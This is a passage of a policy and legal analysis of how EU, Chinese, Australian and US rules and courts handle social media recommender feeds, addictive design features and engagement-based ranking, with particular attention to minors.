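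The procedure is slow. The Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024, after studying a risk assessment the company had submitted in September 2023. BetaNews reported in *TikTok under investigation for failing to protect minors* (2024) that the case already covered addictive design and "rabbit hole effects". The preliminary findings on these came in February and November 2026.

### A second feed that the user can choose

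Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that isn't based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests or behaviour. China similarly requires services to let users switch off personalised recommendation, and choose or delete the labels a service has attached to them. A 2026 Australian proposal also relies on an opt-out.

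A feed without profiling need not be chronological. A platform can comply by showing everyone in a country the same popular videos, chosen by total likes or viewing time. A user who switches off profiling may therefore still get a feed ranked by engagement.

When the alternative feed is chronological, the field experiments provide stronger evidence that it reduces app use than that it reduces polarization. The participants were adults, so the results offer little guidance on how such a feed would affect a 14-year-old's sleep or mood.

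### New York's default for minors

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, takes effect on 25 January 2027. It covers services that provide what it calls "addictive feeds" as a significant part of what they offer. These feeds select or order other users' posts using information associated with the viewer or the viewer's device. Without a parent's consent, a platform may not show such a feed to a user in New York under 18, or send that user notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. Platforms must also use reasonable methods to establish users' ages.

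Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow, search results and private messages. If the platform isn't allowed to show them the personalised feed, it can't give them a worse service or charge them more for that reason.

| Rule | Feed if nobody acts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 38 | The platform's usual feed | The user |
| China's 2022 rules | The platform's usual feed | The user |
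| Australia's proposal | The platform's usual feed | The user |
| New York, under 18 | No feed based on the minor's data | A parent |

The difference in defaults probably matters more than the wording of the rights, because so few people change them.

The New York law defines an addictive feed by whether it uses data about the user, not by what the ranking maximises or how much people use it. A feed that used a teenager's past behaviour to predict which posts she would later call worth her time would need a parent's consent, just like one that used the same data to predict how long she would watch. A list of the most-liked posts in the country would not need consent, because it uses no information about her. The law therefore fits better with the view that personalised selection is itself the problem than with the view that engagement objectives are.

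Regulating signals has a practical advantage, because an inspector can more easily check whether a feed uses a minor's history than whether its objective is good for the minor. Companies are challenging similar laws in other states. Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* reports that Google, Meta and TikTok sued California in November 2026 over its restrictions for users under 16.

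### Infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications in the EU

The Commission's first findings on addictive design concerned TikTok, which has about 170 million users in the EU according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 6 February 2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system". The Commission said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users and, in particular, had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

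The Commission also thought TikTok's remedies were weak because users can easily dismiss its screen-time tools, and parental controls take time and skill to set up. It wanted TikTok to change "the basic design of its service", for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks and adapting the recommender. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform". The maximum fine would be about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

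On 10 July the Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram. It said Meta had disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. It also found that users could easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, including those switched on by default for teenagers. The Commission evidently did not think it was enough to make Instagram's "take a break" reminder a default, since users can still swipe it away.

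The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) suggests changes that include turning autoplay and infinite scroll off by default and making the recommender "less engagement-oriented". The last of these comes closer to regulating the objective than anything in the February statement, but it comes with no test for compliance. Meta could give predicted comments less weight, add a survey score or stop judging ranking changes by daily visits, and describe any of these as less engagement-oriented. Meta disputes the allegations, and TechCentral.ie reported around the start of December that the case was continuing.

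*Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable and the finding's significance largely strategic and symbolic. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA don't mention infinite scroll or autoplay, so the Commission has to show that these features create a systemic risk and that the company's own measures are inadequate. Article 35 does list interface redesign as a way to reduce risk, which supports the Commission's case.

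The experiments on Netflix's autoplay and on batched notifications support limiting autoplay and the timing of notifications better than they support removing every alert. Researchers have rarely tested infinite scroll by itself, so the scientific case for regulating it is weaker.

### An off switch or off by default

The EU is also considering rules that explicitly name such features. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-protection regulation that would replace a directive from 2005. As EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) stresses, the proposal is not yet law, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments had taken a position when the post appeared. The proposal relies on the KIDS Act, a separate proposal from September that deals with minors. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword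 to Legal Category*, note that these two texts are the first in EU legislation to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The Digital Fairness Act would change what an authority has to prove. Under the DSA, the Commission must argue about risks and whether a company's response is adequate. According to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, breaking the proposal's rules on addictive features would count as an unfair practice without the authority having to show that it was likely to distort an average consumer's decision. That would make cases quicker, and a feature could be unlawful even if it didn't harm the company's users.

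The proposal would let adults switch off features such as endless scrolling, but the features could be on by default, and critics have focused on this. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt objects that an off switch hidden in the settings makes users responsible for a choice that the app's design undermines. Her Social Democratic group wants addictive features and personalised recommendations to stay off until a user consents. Her colleague Liesbet Sommen asks why the protection proposed for children in the KIDS Act shouldn't apply to adults. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but thinks it leaves too much to users.

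The low use of existing controls mostly supports the critics, but the experiment with daily time limits on Android phones suggests that an off switch could have some effect if apps had to display it prominently.

The off-by-default rule also has a drawback that its supporters tend to overlook. Many adults like autoplay when they are cooking or listening to music, and legally requiring them to consent to it may add another pop-up that people dismiss without reading. The trade-off is easier for children, because a child's consent counts for less and a parent can act instead.

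The Commission estimates that the proposed measures would prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. That total covers subscription traps, hidden advertising and many other practices, so it is little help in estimating the benefit of regulating infinite scroll.

### Viewing time as a signal

The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, published in July 2025, were its first attempt to influence which signals a ranking uses. They explain what the Commission expects under Article 28 of the DSA, which requires a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. They aren't binding, but most companies now compare their practices with them, and Meta described them as "fully integrated" in its 2026 risk assessment, according to Scott and Jahangir.

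For recommendations to minors, the guidelines favour explicit signals, such as chosen topics, survey answers and requests to see less of something, over implicit ones, such as viewing time and clicks. They also recommend that platforms let minors reset their feeds and, by default, turn off features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay and push notifications.

On 6 November 2026 the Commission applied similar reasoning to TikTok's users of all ages. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feed that shows more of whatever a person interacts with, even if that is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considered that TikTok had neither assessed this risk adequately nor done enough to reduce it. TikTok's efforts to vary its recommendations didn't sufficiently reduce how often people saw similar videos. According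 to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, tapping "not interested" might not change the feed either, because the algorithm gave more weight to viewing time than to a user's request to see less of something.

The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. A senior EU official told AFP that the February findings were about features such as notifications, while the new ones were about the algorithm itself (Khaleej Times, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed*, 2026). The official acknowledged that the EU was targeting TikTok's engagement-based business model.

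According to the Los Angeles Times' *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* (2026), TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". Like the other two sets of findings, these were preliminary when the Commission published them, and it had not announced a fine.

Independent tests partly support TikTok. In the audit that copied accounts interested in cooking, the "not interested" button removed most cooking videos even though the bots had watched each one first, so viewing time didn't always outweigh the button. But the bots rejected every cooking video they were shown, which few people would do. Someone who rejects one video about dieting and watches the next three to the end gives TikTok conflicting signals, and the Commission's complaint is about which signal TikTok follows.

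### Whether removing a signal changes the objective

The demand to disable viewing time could mean several things, because a recommender can use viewing time at different stages. The model can use past viewing time to help predict a user's reactions. Viewing time can also be one of the reactions it predicts, as in TikTok's published formula. Or managers can use viewing time to decide whether to keep a change to the ranking. The Commission's wording seems to cover the first two uses, but not obviously the third.

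Even within the formula, substituting a similar signal can undo the change. Suppose a feed chooses between two videos for a user. She has a 4% chance of liking a video on extreme dieting, would watch it for 40 seconds on average, and has a 70% chance of finishing it. For a cooking video, the figures are 6%, 20 seconds and 40%.

| Rule | Dieting | Cooking | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like 1, each second 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.10 | Dieting |
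| Like 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | Cooking |
| Like 1, finishing the video 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | Dieting |

The last rule does not use seconds, but it still restores the original order. A final decision would need to specify whether finishing a video, replaying it or swiping past it counts as viewing time. The ban may change little if none of these count, but if they all do, TikTok loses most of its information about people who rarely tap anything.

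Managers could also bring viewing time back by testing many sets of weights for likes, comments and shares, and keeping the set that makes people stay longest. The company would still be pursuing time, with likes and comments as proxies, but much less precisely. A model trained on a particular girl's viewing records that she lingers on videos about dieting, information that weights chosen for all users don't contain. Removing viewing time as a signal could therefore weaken rabbit holes even if the company's objective stayed the same, because its predictions about individuals would get worse.

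Viewing time is a sensible signal to regulate first, since it can't distinguish interest from compulsion. But the Commission's own account of the harm includes liking videos as well as watching them, and a girl with an eating disorder may like dieting videos, search for them and select the topic in her settings. A feed based on these explicit signals would keep showing her the videos. Protecting her would require a limit on how much of this material a feed may show in a row, and regulators have reason to be cautious about making such judgements about content.

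Dropping viewing time as a signal could also make the feed worse, because creators would have more reason to beg for likes and comments. It wouldn't bring back the clickbait that led YouTube to adopt viewing time, since TikTok plays videos without waiting for a click.

### How to check compliance

A rule against using a signal, such as watch time, is only useful if someone can tell whether a company obeys it. Auditors could set up three new accounts that like nothing and reject nothing. One account watches every dieting video to the end, and the other two swipe away from dieting videos after two seconds. The difference between the two identical accounts shows how much feeds vary by chance. If, after 200 videos, the share of dieting videos is 5% and 6% on those two accounts and 20% on the first, watch time still influences the feed.

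The test couldn't show whether the system had used the seconds watched, the completed video or the absence of a swipe. The Commission would have to inspect the model's inputs and training code to find out. It would also need the records of managers' launch decisions to learn whether they still select for time. It already has some of this access, since its findings on TikTok and Meta drew on internal data and documents.

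Proof that a company has removed a signal wouldn't show that users are better off. To test this, the Commission could ask TikTok to stop using viewing time to recommend videos to a random group of users, then compare them with the rest on the indicators it accused the company of ignoring, such as minors' use at night and how often people open the app. Outside researchers should label the videos about body image, because a platform that chose its own definition could make exposure appear to fall by counting fewer videos. A survey of well-being would need thousands of answers per group, which is feasible for a service of TikTok's size. The comparison would miss people who switch from TikTok to another app at midnight, unless the researchers also asked volunteers to record all their phone use.

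## American courts: product design, platform immunity and free speech

American judges have to classify a ranking before they can decide who is responsible for it. If users' posts cause the harm, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 usually shields the platform from liability. If the platform's own design causes it, an injured user may be able to sue, as she could sue the maker of a dangerous product. If the ranking expresses the platform's values, the First Amendment's protection of free speech may stop courts and legislatures from interfering.

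### Whether Section 230 covers recommendations

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. Congress passed it long before social media feeds existed, so judges have had to decide whether recommending a post is part of publishing it or a separate act by the platform.

For years, federal appeals courts mostly treated recommendation as publishing. In Force v. Facebook (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their relatives argued that Facebook's algorithms had steered Hamas's posts towards sympathetic users. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled that publishers have always arranged other people's material and that using an algorithm doesn't change this. In Dyroff v. Ultimate Software (2019), a mother sued a discussion site where her son had met the dealer who sold him heroin laced with fentanyl. The Ninth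 Circuit, which covers California, held that the site's recommendations were neutral tools for helping users communicate. The Supreme Court considered the question in Gonzalez v. Google (2023) but didn't answer it, because the plaintiffs' claims seemed to fail on other grounds.

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, disagreed with the other courts in Anderson v. TikTok (2024). Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after trying a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of it in her "For You" feed. Weeks before the ruling, the Supreme Court had written that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts by its own standards. The Third Circuit judges concluded from this that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech. Section 230 covers only other people's information, so TikTok had no immunity for its recommendations.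 The judges added that they might have ruled differently if Nylah had found the video by searching.

Six months later, the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in M.P. v. Meta. The daughter of a pastor killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook was a defective product because its ranking had helped to radicalise the killer. The majority compared ranking posts to a newspaper editor's decision about where to place an article, and held that Section 230 barred her claim even though she had framed it as product liability.

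The newspaper comparison reveals a weak step in Anderson. An editor who chooses which readers' letters to print expresses a judgement, but she also publishes other people's words, so a selection can be both expressive and an act of publishing. The Fourth Circuit's reading, however, protects almost anything a feed does with a post, including choosing to show it to a ten-year-old.

### The Los Angeles verdict

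Lawyers for young users have tried to avoid this dispute by suing over features instead of posts. Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian, brought the first such case to reach a jury. She said that compulsive use of social media since childhood had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, as defendants. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to get around Section 230.

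On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies liable on every count. Jurors found that the companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous and failed to warn users (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, 2026). They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages (KIOS, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million.

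FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* reports that the companies' lawyers questioned whether "social media addiction" is scientifically valid and attributed Kaley's problems to alleged abuse by her parents. Meta said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Google said the case was based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it calls a streaming platform, not a social media site.

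The trial dealt with the platforms' recommenders mostly indirectly. Jurors heard executives questioned about time-spent goals, but the companies' lawyers objected repeatedly when questions came close to content. The reported findings concern each platform's design as a whole, so they don't show whether jurors thought a chronological feed with autoplay would have harmed Kaley less. Kaley's lawyers had to keep posts out of the case, so their focus on infinite scroll isn't evidence that it does more harm than ranking.

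Critics consider this a legal trick. Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) argues that officials who want to punish companies over speech now persuade juries that they are really targeting product design. The objection has some merit, because people wouldn't scroll for hours through posts that bored them. But a feature can have its own effect even if it needs content to work, as autoplay did in the Netflix experiment.

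The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube appealed soon after. The verdict doesn't decide the more than 1,500 similar cases, but it may affect the settlements the companies offer.

### New Mexico's two rulings against Meta

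New Mexico's first trial was about what Meta had told the public. The jury had to count the minors in the state who used Meta's platforms because the company hadn't properly informed them of the risks, or who wouldn't have used them if it had. It counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. A company could lose a similar case however its system ranks content, if it misdescribed the dangers.

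Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second trial, which was about the platforms themselves, without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal claim that states more often bring over polluted water or blocked roads. He compared Meta's platforms to a factory whose pollution spreads beyond its own site, in this case to families, schools and hospitals (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*).

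In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Biedscheid found that maximising engagement was "not the only way such algorithms can be designed". He relied on Arvind Narayanan's testimony that developers set an algorithm's goals and that Meta could choose others, such as education or long-term value to the user. He also cited a 2023 internal presentation in which Meta's ranking for teenagers was described as "especially driven by engagement terms".

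The evidence of harm was much less specific. One expert estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they wouldn't have had without social media, or 21% of those with any mental health concern. These figures imply that about half the age group had a concern, so the definition must be broad. The expert based the estimate on a review of medical literature and a 2023 survey, adjusting for other factors the survey recorded. The survey can't rule out that unhappy teenagers use social media more. The estimate also covers every platform, so it doesn't isolate the effect of Meta's ranking.

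Biedscheid found that the objective was a choice, but decided he couldn't order Meta to change it. MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'* reports that he thought Section 230 didn't protect Meta from liability for its design, but that an order about the algorithm would "directly alter and limit" how the platforms displayed content. He also found the state's proposals for the algorithm "vague and aspirational", according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* reports that he left infinite scroll and autoplay to legislators, partly because the whole industry uses them and banning them only for Meta would put it at a disadvantage.

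The judge's order mostly limits when and how long teenagers use the apps. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) lists a cap of 90 hours a month for users under 18, a ban on push notifications overnight and during school hours, and hidden like counts on young users' posts. Meta must also pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment. The company said it would appeal.

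### The federal cases

Federal courts have combined many lawsuits before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. In 2023 she considered the disputed features one by one and held that Section 230 barred design claims about endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive engagement, but not claims about weak parental controls or accounts that are hard to delete. Jurors in Los Angeles could still consider endless scrolling, which she had ruled out as a basis for a design claim in federal court.

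Meta tried to have the Ninth Circuit settle the matter before any trial, but the court dismissed its appeal on 10 August 2026. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court had no jurisdiction at that stage because Section 230 can provide a defence to liability but not immunity from being sued. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 2,400 lawsuits could proceed with the main question undecided.

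More than 1,300 school districts have filed public nuisance claims over social media, and as of March their first trial was due later in the year. Their claims are harder to prove than Kaley's because they must connect a platform's design to the cost of disruption across a whole school system, and separate the effects of that design from those of users' posts.

The states' trial against Meta opened in August and ended in a settlement. International Business Times UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* reports that Meta may pay up to $17.1 billion by the New York attorney general's count, or about $18 billion by Meta's. Part of that depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and making matching payments, and neither had joined. Meta agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and to let teenagers choose a non-algorithmic feed, which parents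 can make the default. A company can agree to changes that a court might have no power to impose, so the settlement covers ranking, which Biedscheid thought he couldn't change, though it doesn't require a new objective for the ranked feed.

### The question Moody left open

Anderson relied on Moody v. NetChoice, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2024. Laws in Florida and Texas had restricted large platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But a majority said that Facebook and YouTube engage in expression when they apply their own content standards to their main feeds, as a newspaper does when it decides what to print.

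The majority did not rule on feeds that "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also raised doubts about an algorithm that just shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like.

That question arose when NetChoice, a trade group, challenged California's 2024 law SB 976 on behalf of its members. Much like New York's law, SB 976 forbids platforms to show minors feeds based on their personal data without a parent's consent. Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked some other parts of the law but not the restriction on feeds (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2024). In 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that each company would have to sue for itself, because a judge would need facts about each feed to place it on a spectrum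 from those that express a platform's message to those that reflect "users' revealed preferences".

Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately, each saying that its feed carries a message. TikTok said its message was that the videos are consistent with its values and that the user will find them informative or entertaining. Davila rejected all three claims at this stage in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). He treated the companies' message as a sentence with a blank in it: we think you will find ___ interesting. When a company bans nudity or hate speech, its staff fill in the blank with their own judgement. In a personalised feed, which he called a "mirror", a calculation based on the user's history fills it in, so a company that shows someone a string of cat videos hasn't decided that cats are good.

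The companies had argued that people were involved because employees chose to maximise engagement. Davila answered that choosing this objective isn't a message either.

Judging by the published ranking formulas, "mirror" is a poor description of a feed, because new weights can reorder it while the predictions about the user stay the same. Davila also separates moderation, which removes posts, from personalisation, which then sorts the rest, but platforms mix the two when they demote borderline posts in the ranking. His conclusion could still hold despite both points, because a company can strongly influence what people see without expressing a message, as a supermarket does when it puts sweets beside the till.

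Clay Calvert, a free-speech scholar, objects in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* (2026) that the ruling also hurts minors because they lose an efficient way to find lawful content they seem to enjoy. The companies have appealed, and the Ninth Circuit will probably hear arguments in spring 2027.

A stricter California law, AB 1709, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It bars personalised feeds and autoplay for users under 16 even if a parent consents. The three companies sued in November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026), TikTok gives the example of a mother who has set a 30-minute daily limit and judged the feed suitable for her fifteen-year-old, but still can't allow it. This argument is stronger against AB 1709 than against SB 976, which leaves the decision to parents.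 In December, California refused to delay enforcement, saying that the companies had waited too long to sue (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits*).

A Ninth Circuit ruling on SB 976 would influence any challenge to New York's law but wouldn't bind the federal courts there.

### Whether platforms can have it both ways

The two legal protections seem to pull a platform in opposite directions:

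| The platform's account of its ranking | Immunity under Section 230 | Protection as speech |
|---|---|---|
| It expresses our values | Weaker: under Anderson, the selection is the platform's own speech | Stronger: Moody protects editorial judgement |
| It reflects what users do | Stronger: under Dyroff, it is a neutral tool for other people's posts | Weaker: under Davila's order, it has no message |

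Suppose a girl with an eating disorder sees hundreds of dieting videos on TikTok, and her parents sue in Pennsylvania. TikTok would want to argue that other people made the videos and that the feed only responded to what she watched. But it has told a judge in California that its recommendations reflect its values. The parents' lawyers could quote that to argue, as in Anderson, that the recommendations are TikTok's own speech and Section 230 doesn't apply.

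Outside the Third Circuit, the same statement may do TikTok little harm. The Fourth Circuit held that ranking posts is part of publishing them, and on that view a platform can exercise editorial judgement and keep its immunity. A divided New York appeals court went further in Patterson v. Meta (2025), a case about the 2022 supermarket shooting in Buffalo. The majority reasoned that Section 230 protects recommendations if they are publishing and the First Amendment protects them if they are the platform's own speech, so the companies would win in either case. It thought both protections applied. That is why Meta can plead editorial judgement and Section 230 in the same case against AB 1709.

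Even where Anderson applies and a platform loses its immunity, the parents would still have to prove that negligence or a defect caused the girl's injury. TikTok could then raise the First Amendment as a defence, and American courts have rarely held publishers liable for negligently spreading ideas.

A platform could also lose both First Amendment protection and Section 230 immunity. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the usual assumption that less immunity should bring more protection for speech, and notes that Davila's order puts it in doubt. If a personalised feed has no message, the First Amendment doesn't protect it. If a plaintiff then sues over how the feed works rather than over the posts, Section 230 may not protect it either. These conclusions are consistent, since a machine can do harm without expressing anything. But Davila also agreed with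 California that the feeds are "dumb pipes" for other people's speech, a description close to that of the neutral tool that was granted immunity in Dyroff. A company that loses in California could quote him to claim immunity when someone sues it for damages.

Neither account in the table fits a real feed, because the predictions come from users' behaviour, staff choose the weights, and some rules express a view about content, such as YouTube's refusal to recommend flat-Earth videos even when viewers find them satisfying. A court that took this into account would have to consider each part separately. Weights on predicted viewing time would have a weak claim to be speech, while demoting falsehoods would have a strong one.

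A feed that ranks posts by a published list of values, or by approval from opposing camps, has a better claim to First Amendment protection than one that ranks by predicted clicks, because someone decided what deserved to spread. Under Davila's reasoning, legislators would have more freedom to restrict an engagement ranking than one that openly takes sides. This could give companies an incentive to build editorial judgments into their rankings. Neither SB 976 nor New York's law makes this distinction.
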